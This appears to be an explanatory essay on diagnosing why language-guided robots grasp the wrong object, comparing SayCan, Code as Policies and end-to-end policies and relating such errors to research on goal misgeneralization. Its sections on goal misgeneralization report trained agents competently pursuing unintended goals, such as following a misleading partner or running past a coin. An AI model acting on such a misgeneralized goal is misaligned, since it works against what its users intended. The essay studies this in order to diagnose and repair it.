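# Attributing Wrong-Object Errors in Modular and End-to-End Robots

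## What a referent error is and what it takes to explain one

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has to connect the words to things it can see and touch. The referent of a word or phrase is the object in the scene that it picks out, and a referent error occurs when the robot acts on some other object or place. Engineers need to explain these errors to repair the right part of the robot. AI safety researchers also care because a machine that pursued the wrong goal can look, from the outside, exactly like one that pursued the right goal with bad information.

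Suppose a can of Coke and a can of Pepsi stand side by side on a kitchen counter, the Coke on the left. A person asks a robot for a Coke. The robot drives up, reaches out, closes its gripper on the Pepsi and carries it back. At least five different faults could lie behind this:

- The language software misread the request and passed on "a cola".
- The detector, the program that finds and names objects in the camera image, put the label "Coke" on the Pepsi.
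- The request and the labels were right, but the step that picks a target picked the Pepsi, perhaps because it stood nearer.
- The software picked the real Coke, but the distance estimate placed it ten centimetres too far to the right, where the Pepsi stands.
- Everything up to the motion was right, and the arm slipped, pushed the Coke aside and closed on its neighbour.

A video might reveal the slip, because the Coke would rock or fall over. The other four faults produce the same video, in which the robot reaches smoothly to the right-hand can, grasps it firmly and delivers it. Yet they need very different repairs. New labelled photographs would help the detector but not a badly calibrated depth camera. Attribution means assigning a failure to the component or internal process that caused it, and for referent errors it usually requires more evidence than the video.

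### Pipelines and single networks

How much more an investigator can learn depends on how the robot is built. A modular pipeline consists of separate components that pass recorded, readable results to one another. An end-to-end policy is one trained network that maps images and an instruction to robot actions. Many recent end-to-end policies start from a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and outputs text. Engineers then train this model further to produce motion, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA).

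```
Modular pipeline
"bring me a Coke" → language model → target name
camera image → detector → labelled boxes
target name + labelled boxes → selection → chosen box
chosen box + depth → position → planner, controller → motion

End-to-end policy
camera image + "bring me a Coke" → one network → motion
```

*Using Domain Knowledge to Correct Anchoring Errors in a Cognitive Architecture* (Mininger and Laird, 2019) describes a working pipeline for a tabletop arm. A Kinect depth camera produces a cloud of 3D points. A perceptual component divides the cloud into objects and classifies each object's colour, shape and size, with a confidence between zero and one. Another component tracks which object is which over time, and a reasoning component plans and sends commands to the arm. An investigator can inspect what each component passes to the next. The end-to-end policy also computes many intermediate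 values, but nobody has labelled any of them as the position of the Coke.

### Binding a word to a thing

Most of the trouble in the kitchen concerns binding, the step that links a word or symbol to a particular region, object or position in the sensor data. Roboticists studied it as "anchoring" long before they put language models into robots. In *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000) defined anchoring as creating and maintaining a correspondence between symbols and percepts that refer to the same physical objects. They observed that every robot with a symbolic component must do this somehow, but found no systematic study of it in the literature. Anchoring is a narrower problem than how symbols get their meaning in general. In *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, Coradeschi and Loutfi limit it to physical objects, so it covers "cup-22"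 but not "blue".

*Have another look*, by Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues, gives an example from a rescue project in which a robot searches a burnt building for dangerous gas bottles. The planner issues the action GoNear(b1), where b1 stands for "a tall green gas bottle". The motor routine behind GoNear cannot use that phrase because it steers by the position of a region in the camera image. So a function named Find looks for a region that matches the description and creates an anchor, a record that links the symbol b1, the matching region and estimated properties such as colour and position. While the robot drives, another function, Track, updates the position. If something temporarily hides the bottle, Reacquire restores the link when the bottle comes back into view.

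Three of the five kitchen faults each affect a different part of such a record. If the language software misreads the request, the symbol has the wrong description. If the detector mislabels the Pepsi, the description is right but is linked to the wrong region. If the distance estimate is off, the description and region are right but the stored position is wrong.

Broxvall and colleagues also sort the ways matching can go wrong. A match is complete when everything in the description agrees with what the robot has observed, and partial when some property remains unobserved. A can with its logo turned to the wall is only a partial match for "Coke", so the robot should drive round and look. Their system plans such inspection trips automatically, starting from an explicit list of hypotheses about which object is the requested one. A second distinction is between indefinite requests, such as "a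 Coke", which any Coke satisfies, and definite ones, such as "the Coke I put down earlier". If two identical cans completely match a definite request, further looking won't help, because the description has too little detail to single one out.

Attribution is harder when a percept is misleading. Broxvall and colleagues mention a robot that mistakes a reflection for a colour mark. The match then succeeds, and the log shows a binding to the wrong object with no sign of error. Mininger and Laird describe a related problem with logs that hold only symbols. If the tracker loses an object and gives it a new identifier, the log looks the same as if one object had vanished and another had appeared. They therefore also give the reasoning component the objects' measured volumes and positions, and have it keep its own set of anchors to compare with the incoming ones. In the tabletop system, a disagreement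 of more than two centimetres about an object's position triggers an inquiry. An investigator likewise needs both the target's name and the sensor data to which the system attached it.

### A wrong goal or a missing ability

Explaining an error by binding places it in the robot's machinery. Safety researchers have mostly asked instead what the machine was trying to achieve. Their central term is goal misgeneralization, in which a system in a new situation keeps the abilities needed for the intended goal but competently pursues another goal. In a capability failure, the system lacks one of those abilities in the new situation.

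*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both goal misgeneralization and capability failure with one simulated agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, often with a partner to follow that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization by following it past every obstacle and repeatedly incurring penalties, even though the penalties were part of its input. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which they count as a capability failure.

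Shah and colleagues' definition has two conditions. In the test setting, the model must have the capabilities needed for the intended goal, and its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal but consistent with some other. They define both capability and consistency by what the model does. A model is capable of a task if quick tuning, such as a better prompt or a little extra training, gets it to perform the task well, though they offer this notion of capability as provisional. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, one can view that behaviour as performing the corresponding task well. The definition does not require the model to represent the goal or desire it.

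It is unclear whether the robot that fetched the Pepsi made a referent error. Its driving, reaching and grasping plainly remained intact, and "fetch the right-hand can" describes what it did, but the video contains no evidence of whether it could tell a Coke from a Pepsi in that kitchen. If it could not, the case does not meet the condition on capabilities and is a capability failure, however purposeful the fetch looked.

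The answer is less clear when quick tuning would fix the fault. Suppose twenty labelled photographs would fix the detector. The robot then arguably counts as capable of the intended task, and its consistent delivery of Pepsi counts as goal misgeneralization, though an engineer would call it a perception bug. Shah and colleagues partly take this approach themselves. In an appendix, they redescribe well-known errors of image classifiers as wrong goals. One classifier, whose training photographs showed wolves only with snow, has the goal of detecting snow on this reading. The upside-down view is also a perception fault, but they classify it as a capability failure because it led to incoherent behaviour. They distinguish coherent from incoherent failures, and perception faults can cause either. The verdict can also depend on whether one asks about the detector or the whole robot, a difficulty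 that comes up again with Code as Policies, a system in which a language model writes the robot's program.

### The agents-and-devices test

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two kinds of failure with a statistical test. The test comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which examines how an observer could judge from behaviour alone whether a system pursues a goal or merely reacts to its inputs.

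The test compares two explanations of a recorded path through a grid of squares. The device explanation is a set of reflexes: given the kind of square ahead and the last move, it assigns probabilities to the next move. The agent explanation is a goal, in the original experiment one of four coloured balloons, plus the assumption that the system usually takes a best step towards it and otherwise errs at some unknown rate. The observer need not guess the particular reflexes or the particular goal, because the calculation averages over all the candidates of each type. Let D be the resulting probability of the path if the system is a device, and A its probability if the system is an agent. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

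P(agent | path) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues found that A was about 940 times as large as D when the system took a straight path to the magenta balloon. When the system ran in circles for 25 steps, D, the value for the device explanation, exceeded A by a far larger factor.

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and A exceeds D on average over its paths. They checked this in a small maze where any accessible square could be the goal. A policy that walked to where the goal had been in training had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. A robust policy that found the goal wherever it was had the same probability, so the two can be distinguished only by their reward. A policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere scored 0.0674. In this toy setting, the test therefore distinguishes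 purposeful failure from breakdown, as they intended. They concede that outside such settings a useful prior over goals is hard to define and the computation quickly becomes intractable.

It cannot tell a wrong goal from a misperceived target. Consider two robots in the kitchen. One has the goal of fetching the Pepsi and perceives both cans correctly. The other has the goal of fetching the Coke and perceives the right-hand can as the Coke. The best path for either is the straight path to the right-hand can, so if they plan and err alike,

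P(path | goal Pepsi, correct percept) = P(path | goal Coke, swapped percept)

Both explanations account for the path better than any set of reflexes does, so the test result is "agent" in either case. The path is equally probable under each explanation, so observing it doesn't change their relative odds. An investigator who thought a swapped label was ten times as likely as a wrong goal before the fetch should still think so afterwards.

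The problem does not arise in the maze of Langosco and colleagues, because each candidate goal is a square to be reached. A path to the wrong square is evidence for the goal of reaching that square, and no candidate describes a policy that aims at the right thing but has the wrong position for it. The general theory of Orseau and colleagues allows such a candidate, since the agent's model of its surroundings can be imperfect, but their experiment varies only the balloon.

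Langosco and colleagues' first example shows how easily a failure of recognition can be confused with a wrong goal. They write that an agent trained on a coin in a fixed place "might not recognize the coin" elsewhere and may competently navigate to the wrong position. Taken literally, this is a failure of recognition, but they present it as an example of a wrong goal. One of their experiments is ambiguous in the same way. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Its paths are consistent both with having yellow things as its goal and with mistaking the gem for the line.

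### How far more behaviour helps

One fetch is weak evidence, but an investigator can run more. Swapping the two cans tests whether the robot is fetching the right-hand can or the Pepsi. Shah and colleagues ran a similar test in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always stood at the far end of the level during training. When the coin stood elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end. They then made the coin invisible, and the agent earned nearly the same reward as before, which suggests that it had hit displaced coins only by accident. The experiment is good evidence that the coin did not guide the agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent failed to detect the coin or detected it and ran on.

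Psychologists face the same problem with people and treat what a person perceives as a separate unknown. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) built a model that jointly infers an actor's beliefs, desires and percepts from how the actor moves. Movement can provide evidence about perception when it includes looking. If a robot stops at the Pepsi, turns its camera and drives on to the Coke, an observer can infer something about what it had and had not seen. A single direct grasp reveals very little. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) applies the idea to mistaken beliefs about how one's actions affect the world. An action that looks poor may be nearly optimal given the actor's own faulty model of those effects. Estimating that model made inferences about people's intentions more accurate,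 both in simulation and in a study with 12 participants.

These methods work because they assume something about how the actor plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without such assumptions one cannot uniquely split a policy into a planning algorithm and a reward. They also proved that neither observing the policy in more environments nor preferring simple explanations removes the ambiguity. The same problem arises in the kitchen if object recognition counts as part of the planner. A robot that brings a Pepsi in every kitchen, whenever anyone asks for a Coke, may have the wrong goal and recognize both drinks correctly, or it may have the right goal and consistently swap their labels. Observing it in more kitchens would not show which explanation is correct.

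### Looking inside

Engineers can inspect a robot's internal steps, unlike a person's, and they have two common procedures for doing so. The first-error rule attributes the failure to the earliest step whose output was wrong and was not later corrected. In ground-truth substitution, engineers replace one component's output with the correct value and check whether the failure disappears. The two procedures give the following results for the modular robot in the kitchen, with one fault at a time.

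| Fault | Earliest wrong result in the log | Earliest correct value that brings the Coke |
|---|---|---|
| Request misread | target name | target name |
| Pepsi labelled "Coke" | labels on the boxes | labels on the boxes |
| Wrong can selected | chosen box | chosen box |
| Coke located wrongly | position | position |
| Arm slipped | none before the motion | none before the motion |

The word "earliest" matters in the last column. Feeding a correct position straight to the planner would also fix an error caused by a wrong label, because nothing before the position then has any effect. A successful substitution shows only that the fault lay at that point or upstream, so the investigator has to start with the request and work towards the arm. When two faults coincide, the procedures can give different answers. The rule attributes the error to the misread request, but correcting the request still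 yields a Pepsi because the labels are also swapped. Researchers who study household robots disagree about which answer to prefer.

Both procedures presuppose results that someone can read and replace. Whether a given robot supplies them comes down to three questions:

1. What intermediate result identifies the target?
2. Can an investigator replace that result with the truth?
3. Does the motion depend on it?

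When all three questions have good answers, the investigator can usually tell a wrong goal from a misperceived target. If the logged target is the Coke, but the box is around the Pepsi and the arm follows the box, the robot had the right target and misperceived it. If the logged target is the Pepsi and the box is correct, the robot had the wrong goal. An end-to-end policy may provide no answer to the first question, in which case the investigator has to rely on the video and whatever further trials are possible in the kitchen.

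The question about motion is easy to skip because a readable result that names a target already looks like an explanation. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall that closes the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Judging by the critic alone, the target was the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. A robot that prints a box around the Coke before it moves needs the same kind of check, in which researchers shift the box to another object and see whether the arm goes there.

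## SayCan and the product of two scores

SayCan is a modular robot system with no such box to shift. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) used it to connect a large language model to a kitchen robot at Google, a wheeled base with one arm and a two-fingered gripper. The system chooses each step by multiplying two scores, and engineers can log both. But when the robot picks up the wrong can, they often can't determine the cause from those scores.

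### How the robot chooses its next step

Someone who asks a language model for help with a spilled drink may get the advice to use a vacuum cleaner, whether or not the robot has one. Ahn and colleagues therefore gave the robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the coke can". The language model scores these descriptions instead of writing a plan freely. The system then repeats four steps:

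1. The language model takes the instruction and the steps so far, and gives each description a probability of coming next in the plan.
2. For each skill, a separate function estimates how likely the robot is to complete it from its current state. Ahn and colleagues call this estimate an affordance.
3. The program multiplies the two numbers, and the robot executes the skill with the largest product.
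4. The program adds that skill's description to the plan and starts again, until "done" has the largest product.

For a skill with description d, the rule is

score(d) = P(d | instruction, earlier steps) × P(success | current state, d)

If the first factor is the probability that the skill is the right one, and a failed skill makes no progress, the product is proportional to the probability that the skill moves the task forward. In practice, the first factor is the language model's probability for a piece of text, so it also depends on wording. Ahn and colleagues warn that a misspelt description, or "a" in place of "an", can distort the scores. If every example in the prompt is about apples, the score for apples will also be distorted.

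For picking things up, the second factor comes from a value function, here a network that takes the camera image and the skill's description and estimates the chance of success. Its raw output v generally bottomed out near 0.2 when a skill was impossible and peaked near 0.5 when it succeeded, so Ahn and colleagues rescaled it:

affordance = clamp((v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), 0, 1)

Here "clamp" turns negative results into 0 and results above 1 into 1. The affordance of driving somewhere depends on the distance. Putting an object down always gets 1, and "done" always gets 0.1 so that the robot stops when nothing else is feasible.

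### A worked example

Suppose someone asks for a Coke and the robot has driven to the counter. All the numbers here are invented.

| Skill | Language-model score | Value-function score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the Coke | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| pick up the Pepsi | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

In the invented example, the robot picks up the Pepsi. According to the log, the language model scored the Coke three times as high as the Pepsi, but the value function scored the Pepsi eight times as high as the Coke, so the value function decided the outcome. The rule is working as designed, and the same arithmetic produces the correct action in an example on the project's website. There, Ahn and colleagues show the language model giving its top score to "pick up the sponge" before the robot can do so. The low affordance overrides that score, and the robot goes to find the sponge first.

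The log does not show why the score was 0.1. There may have been no Coke in view, the value function may have failed to recognise one that was there, or it may have recognised a can wedged against the wall, where the arm usually fails.

Ground-truth substitution changes the outcome only if the network failed to recognise a Coke that was easy to grasp. The correct value might then be 0.8, which raises the product to 0.48, and the robot picks up the Coke. If the can was wedged, 0.1 was already correct. If there was no Coke, the correct value is 0 and the Pepsi's lead grows. In both of these cases, the remaining possible causes are the language model, which gave 0.2 to a drink nobody requested, and the multiplication rule, which lets a drink that is easy to grasp outscore the one requested.

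The correct value is also hard to obtain. Anyone can draw a box around the Coke in a photograph, but it takes repeated attempts to find the true chance that a particular arm will grasp that particular can.

The first-error rule doesn't help much either. Neither score depends on the other, so neither is the earlier step. Either raising the Coke's value above about 0.27 or lowering the Pepsi's language-model score below 0.075 would make the robot pick up the Coke, even if only one of those numbers was wrong.

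This makes it harder to tell a wrong goal from a misperceived target. In the kitchen pipeline described earlier, the software chooses a target name and then looks for the object. In SayCan, the camera image affects which name the software chooses. Here the language model ranked the Coke first, but the software chose the Pepsi because of an estimate made from the image. The log reads "pick up the Pepsi", which would normally be evidence of a wrong goal.

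### One noun, two networks

On the real robot, the value function and the policy that moved the arm were two networks, and each took the camera image and a description such as "pick up the coke can" as input. The robot had no separate object detector to produce these numbers.

The policy learned by imitation from 68,000 demonstrations, which human operators recorded with virtual-reality controllers on ten robots over 11 months, and from 12,000 successful episodes that the robots had produced themselves. The value function learned by trial and error in a simulated kitchen, using images that another network had made more realistic. It needed full-size images, while the policy worked with half-size ones. Ahn and colleagues kept both networks because the imitation policies succeeded more often, but only trial-and-error training produced value functions.

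The value function and the policy are separate networks trained on different data. Each links the words "coke can" to pixels without outputting a box or a label, and the two can disagree. The value function might respond to the Coke and give 0.8, and the policy might then reach for the Pepsi. The log would show the right skill and a high score, even though the gripper holds the wrong can. The value function might also miss a Coke that the policy would have grasped. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot easily react when a skill fails despite a high value.

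An engineer could look for such disagreements by comparing two arm movements. To compute the value, the software searches for the movement with the highest estimated success. If that movement heads for the left-hand can and the policy moves towards the right-hand one, the networks have probably matched the noun to different cans. The cans must be far enough apart for the two movements to be distinguishable.

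The published illustration of the value function is weaker evidence. "Pick up the red bull can" and "pick up the apple" have high values when both objects are in view, and no pick skill has a high value when the robot is crossing an empty space. The values respond to what is in the image, but the contrast with an empty space doesn't show that the network distinguishes one can from another. A better test would put only a Pepsi in view and check the value for picking up the Coke.

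The robot also used the noun to navigate to the counter. Ahn and colleagues assumed that object locations were known, so "find a coke can" sent the robot to stored coordinates. An investigator can read and correct those coordinates, but they only bring the robot to the right counter.

The skill descriptions also limit what the robot can target, because they name kinds of objects rather than particular ones. In one test instruction, the user mentions a Pepsi opened earlier and asks for an open can. No skill description distinguishes an open Pepsi from a sealed one, so if both are on the counter, the policy determines which one the robot takes, and the plan does not record which one it was.

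Ahn and colleagues also released a simulated tabletop version, in which an arm moves coloured blocks and bowls. This version does have a detector, ViLD, which searches an image for objects described in words. ViLD supplies the affordances because the arm policy has no value function. CLIPort, a separate network that takes an image and a phrase, predicts where to pick and place. The tabletop version therefore also binds "blue block" to an object twice, once in ViLD and once in CLIPort. If ViLD labels a green block as blue, correcting the label changes which steps are available, but CLIPort still predicts the pick location from the image.

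### Plans and executions

Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. The setting had 15 objects and five known locations. Three human raters judged whether the chosen sequence of skills could carry out the instruction, regardless of what the arm then did. Three raters also watched the robot and judged whether it had completed the task. In both cases, two votes out of three counted as success.

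The results below are for the version of August 2022, which used Google's PaLM language model.

| Instructions | Plan, mock kitchen | Execution, mock kitchen | Plan, real kitchen | Execution, real kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |
| Abstract nouns ("Bring me a fruit") | 67% | 47% | 60% | 40% |
| Explicit steps ("Move the rice chips to the far counter") | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |

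When Ahn and colleagues removed the value functions and chose skills by the language-model score alone, the planning rate fell from 84% to 67%. The value functions therefore prevent many bad plans, even though they can also lead the robot to choose a Pepsi over a Coke because the Pepsi is easier to get.

Instructions with abstract nouns did worse than those with unusual verbs, for which the planning rate in the mock kitchen was 100%. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the robot having to choose among 20 objects and places but only six verbs. Each group contained just 15 instructions, so one instruction shifts a percentage by almost seven points. Results for single instructions come from the earlier version, which used a language model called FLAN. "Bring me a soda" led to a valid plan in both kitchens, but the planner failed in both when the instruction specified which soda by adding "from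 the table".

The instructions with explicit steps left the planner little to interpret, and their planning success rate was the same in both kitchens. Their execution success rate nearly halved in the real kitchen, so something went wrong after the planner chose a skill. But a failed execution could mean that the robot dropped a bag, missed a grasp or picked up the wrong object.

### What the error split covers

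Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances. This split appears to cover only planning errors, not everything that went wrong in the kitchen. The caption to the failure cases in their appendix gives the split directly after the planning success rate of 84%. The two categories also add up to 100%, which leaves no share for execution errors such as dropping a can.

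SayCan's planning rate was 84% on 101 instructions, so about 16 plans failed. The split is therefore ten or eleven language-model errors and five or six affordance errors, which is a small sample for percentages. In the mock kitchen, about ten more instructions had a valid plan but failed in execution. In the real kitchen, the execution rate was 21 percentage points below the planning rate. The split doesn't assign any of these execution failures to a component.

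Referent errors can therefore count as either planning or execution failures. If a low value for the Coke gives the Pepsi the higher combined score, the plan fails and the error counts against the affordances. If the plan reads "pick up the coke can" and the policy grasps the Pepsi, the raters would accept the plan and reject the execution, and the split would exclude the error.

The robot does not take the wrong object in any of the three failures illustrated in the appendix. In one, the affordance model failed to identify either of two bags of chips "as pickable", although the language model sent the robot to the counter twice. In another, the same happened with a sponge. In the third, the language model ended a long task too early. "Pickable" is ambiguous in the same way as the invented 0.1, because the caption does not show whether the sponge was unrecognised or hard to grasp.

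Ahn and colleagues come closest to discussing wrong-object errors when they report that the planner struggled with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", and with ambiguous references such as drinks with caffeine. They had some success with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the language model writes an explanation before it scores the skills. When someone asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and the plan followed. They show a few successful examples but give no success rate. The explanation is still useful for attribution because it records a target before any affordance enters the calculation. If the target was the Coke in the explanation but the Pepsi in the chosen skill, an investigator could see that it had changed.

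### Object lists for the planner

SayCan's language model received no description of the scene, so the camera could influence a plan only through the affordances. Two follow-up systems from 2022 gave the planner an explicit list of objects.

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia et al., 2022) added text to the language model's prompt after each step, including whether the last skill had succeeded and which objects were present. It compared this method with SayCan in 120 kitchen trials, and people deliberately made skills fail in some of them. SayCan succeeded in 30.8% of the trials. Reports of success or failure raised the rate to 48.7%, and adding object lists raised it to 60.4%. In the kitchen trials, people supplied the object lists, so the planner had near-perfect information about what was there, while the arm still relied on its own trained policies. The language model sometimes ignored the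 feedback and proposed skills for objects that were not in the scene, so a correct object list in the log does not prove that the planner used it.

Their real tabletop robot was easier to diagnose. A detector called MDETR produced the object list, and a scripted routine lowered a suction gripper onto the centre of the target's bounding box. Because the same box put the object on the planner's list and guided the arm, an investigator could move the box and expect the arm to follow. Code as Policies allows a similar test, since its programs also call a detector.

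*Open-vocabulary Queryable Scene Representations for Real World Planning* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2022) replaced SayCan's stored coordinates with a map called NLMap. The robot first explores the room and cuts out every region of its images that looks like an object, without naming the objects. For each region it stores a numerical summary of the image, an estimated size and a 3D position. When an instruction arrives, a language model proposes relevant object names, and the software looks for regions whose summaries match them. The planner receives only the objects that match well enough. *Whose Is This?* (2026) builds on the same map for a robot that infers who owns an object.

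Chen and colleagues compared NLMap with a version of SayCan that had the true object locations, which amounts to replacing a whole stage with ground truth. Over 20 tasks, NLMap succeeded in 60% and this version of SayCan in 65%, a difference of one task. Two of the instructions contained deliberate typos, "ppsi" and "chpis", and NLMap failed on both. Chen and colleagues could trace one failure to the step that proposes object names and the other to the step that matches a name to a picking skill. These diagnoses are more precise than "affordance error", and they were possible because both steps produce readable text.

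NLMap still uses the picking skills of a SayCan-style robot. It matches each object name to the most similar skill on a fixed list, so "pick up the red can" becomes "pick up coke can" even if the red can holds something else. The policy then finds the can in the camera image on its own. Correcting the Coke's position on the map would change where the robot drives, but not which can it grasps once it arrives.

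## Code as Policies and the detector behind a function call

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), another Google system, uses a language model to write a short program for each instruction. The program calls a detector to find the object and scripted routines to move the arm, instead of a trained grasping network like SayCan's. An investigator can read every line of the program.

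### From instruction to program

The language model was Codex, which OpenAI had trained to write code. Its prompt begins with hints, such as a line that imports the functions available on the robot. A few examples follow, each an instruction written as a comment with the matching Python code below it. The new instruction comes last, also as a comment, and the model writes the code for it. The software checks this code for a few forbidden operations and then runs it.

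These programs can calculate, whereas SayCan can only choose among fixed skills. For "move the coke can a bit to the right", one program reads the gripper's position after the grasp and adds ten centimetres. A program can also call other programs, such as a helper named parse_obj for a phrase like "the sky-colored block". The language model then writes further code that picks a name such as "blue block" from a list of objects. On the real robots, engineers had written that list in advance.

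Object positions came from two detectors that are also used in systems related to SayCan. The tabletop and whiteboard arms used MDETR, and a wheeled robot in an office kitchen used ViLD. Both detectors take a phrase and an image and return a box and a mask, which marks the object's pixels. A depth camera measures the distance at those pixels, and the software converts the result into coordinates the arm can use.

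Liang and colleagues demonstrated their system on real robots but did not measure success rates there, and in their simulated tests a scripted detector supplied the objects' names and locations. On detection errors, they therefore offer only a remark that inaccurate detections could account for many of the real-world failures.

### A flawless program that picks up the Pepsi

The following program is invented, but it uses function names from the paper. The Coke again stands to the left of the Pepsi.

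```
# pick up the coke can.
x, y, z = get_obj_pos("coke can")
robot.open_gripper()
robot.move_gripper(x, y, z)
robot.close_gripper()
```

The robot picks up the Pepsi. If the engineers recorded what went in and out of each function, the log might read as follows.

| Logged value | Content | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| String passed to the detector | "coke can" | correct |
| Box returned | around the right-hand can | wrong can |
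| Position computed from the box | centre of the right-hand can | correct for that box |
| Position sent to the gripper | the same numbers | correct copy |
| Position the gripper reached | the same, within a few millimetres | correct motion |

This log rules out a misread request, a bad distance estimate and a slip of the arm, so under the first-error rule the fault is in the box. Ground-truth substitution confirms this, because the same program picks up the Coke when given a box around the left-hand can. All three questions about intermediate results have good answers here, because the box identifies the target, an engineer can replace it, and the gripper moves to the location it marks.

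The source of an error inside get_obj_pos can still be ambiguous. A detector usually outputs several boxes with scores, and some line of code picks one. Unless the log keeps all the scores, a reader can't tell whether the detector gave the Pepsi the highest score or the code picked it even though another box scored higher.

The program's text also leaves out more on the real robots than in this example. The kitchen robot's function pick_obj("coke can") uses ViLD detections internally, and the tabletop routine for picking and placing also takes the name of the object to pick. A program might look up the can's position, drive there and then call pick_obj, which may detect the can again in a new image. Correcting the first position would then fix the drive but not the grasp, as with SayCan's map. Unlike with SayCan, an engineer can open pick_obj and correct the box there.

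A program that checks its own work may not catch a wrong-object error. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the gripper keeps approaching until a function reports that the "coke can" is in the gripper. If that function relies on the same detector that mistook a Pepsi for the Coke, it will report success when the gripper is holding the Pepsi.

### Whether the goal was right

Judged by the language model's output, the robot had the right goal but misperceived the target. The request was for a Coke, the program contains "coke can", and no better string was available.

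Someone who watches only the robot might describe it differently. Suppose the Coke comes in a white holiday can and the Pepsi in a red promotional one. The detector's training photographs showed Coke in red cans, so it now gives its highest "coke can" score to the reddest can. Whenever anyone asks for a Coke, the robot finds the red can, steers round the toaster and delivers it. If somebody moves the red can, the robot follows it. The description "it fetches red cans" predicts all of this, and the robot's behaviour is as purposeful as it would be if it had the intended goal.

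Shah and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization only if the robot were also able to fetch the Coke. Their quick-tuning test allows a reworded prompt, so an engineer can try the detector on the same photograph with another phrase. These scores are invented.

| Phrase given to the detector | White Coke can | Red Pepsi can |
|---|---|---|
| "coke can" | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| "can with Coca-Cola lettering" | 0.70 | 0.25 |

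In this case the detector could tell the cans apart all along, so the delivery looks less like a capability failure and more like a wrong goal. Real detectors also depend on wording in this way. Liang and colleagues found that MDETR detected blocks more reliably when they asked for a "square" than when they asked for a "block".

To pass the test, a phrase has to succeed on many photographs, with the cans in different places, because an uninformative phrase still ranks two cans correctly half the time. An engineer who tries ten such phrases on one photograph has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one that seems to work, if their results are independent. The phrase also shouldn't give away which can is the Coke. "White can" would produce the right box, but it would show only that the detector can recognise white, because the engineer has already identified the Coke.

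If neither rewording nor a little extra training helps, both sides can agree that the error is a capability failure. If the fault is easy to repair, the definition awkwardly implies that the closer the detector was to being right, the stronger the case for saying that the robot had the wrong goal.

A defender of the first verdict can reply that the string "coke can" is the only goal the system explicitly represents, and that it controls what the robot does. If an engineer changes the string to "apple", the robot fetches an apple, which a robot whose goal was simply to fetch red cans would not do. To cover both requests, the outside observer has to restate the goal as "fetch whatever the detector scores highest for the words in the program". That goal already includes the detector's mistake, and the two sides now disagree mainly about whether to count the mistake as part of the goal.

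This reply assumes that "coke can" means in the program what it means in English. In the robot, the string affects the arm only through the detector, which links it to red cans. The reply also assumes that nothing else in the system affects the choice of target. An engineer can verify that here by reading the code, but it would be false in SayCan, where the value function can overrule the language model.

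The outside description assumes that goals are patterns in behaviour, as Shah and colleagues do, and that the whole robot is one model. But their account of misgeneralization concerns a learned function, two versions of which do equally well on the training data and then differ in a new situation. The detector fits that account because "find the Coke" and "find the red can" gave the same answers on its training photographs, whereas nobody trained the whole robot. Under a strict reading of the definition, the wrong goal belongs to the detector, and calling it the robot's goal extends the definition.

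The component-level description is more useful for a repair, because it identifies the part to change and lets the engineer correctly predict that requests for apples will be fine. The system-level description is a better warning to anyone who supervises the robot by reading its programs, because they would approve this program every time even though the robot would always deliver a Pepsi.

### Errors that fall between parts

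Referent errors can also arise when each part's output is defensible. Suppose the engineers' list of objects contains only "soda can". The language model turns "a Coke" into "soda can", the closest name on the list, and the detector returns a box around the Pepsi, which is also a soda can. Either a more specific string or a different box would bring the Coke, so substitution does not single out one part. The fault lies in the vocabulary the engineers gave both parts. Liang and colleagues ran into a related limit on the tabletop. Their prompt supported only sets of unique objects, because they had no good way to track duplicates from one detection to the next.

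Relations between objects cause a different problem. For "the can on the left", the language model can write code that compares positions:

```
names = ["coke can", "pepsi can"]
xs = [get_obj_pos(name)[0] for name in names]
target = names[xs.index(min(xs))]
```

Here perception comes before the choice of a name. If the detector swaps the two cans, the target becomes "pepsi can", although the Coke is on the left. Someone reading a log that recorded only this name would think the planner had the wrong goal, even though its code was correct. If the detector makes the same swap again during the grasp, the robot still brings the right can, because the Coke is now labeled "pepsi can". If only one of the two detections were corrected, the robot would bring the wrong can.

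The comparison itself can also be wrong. The code above assumes that smaller x values are further left, which is true from only one side of the table. A person sitting opposite the robot may mean the other can, in which case the robot will choose the wrong one even though every number in the log is correct.

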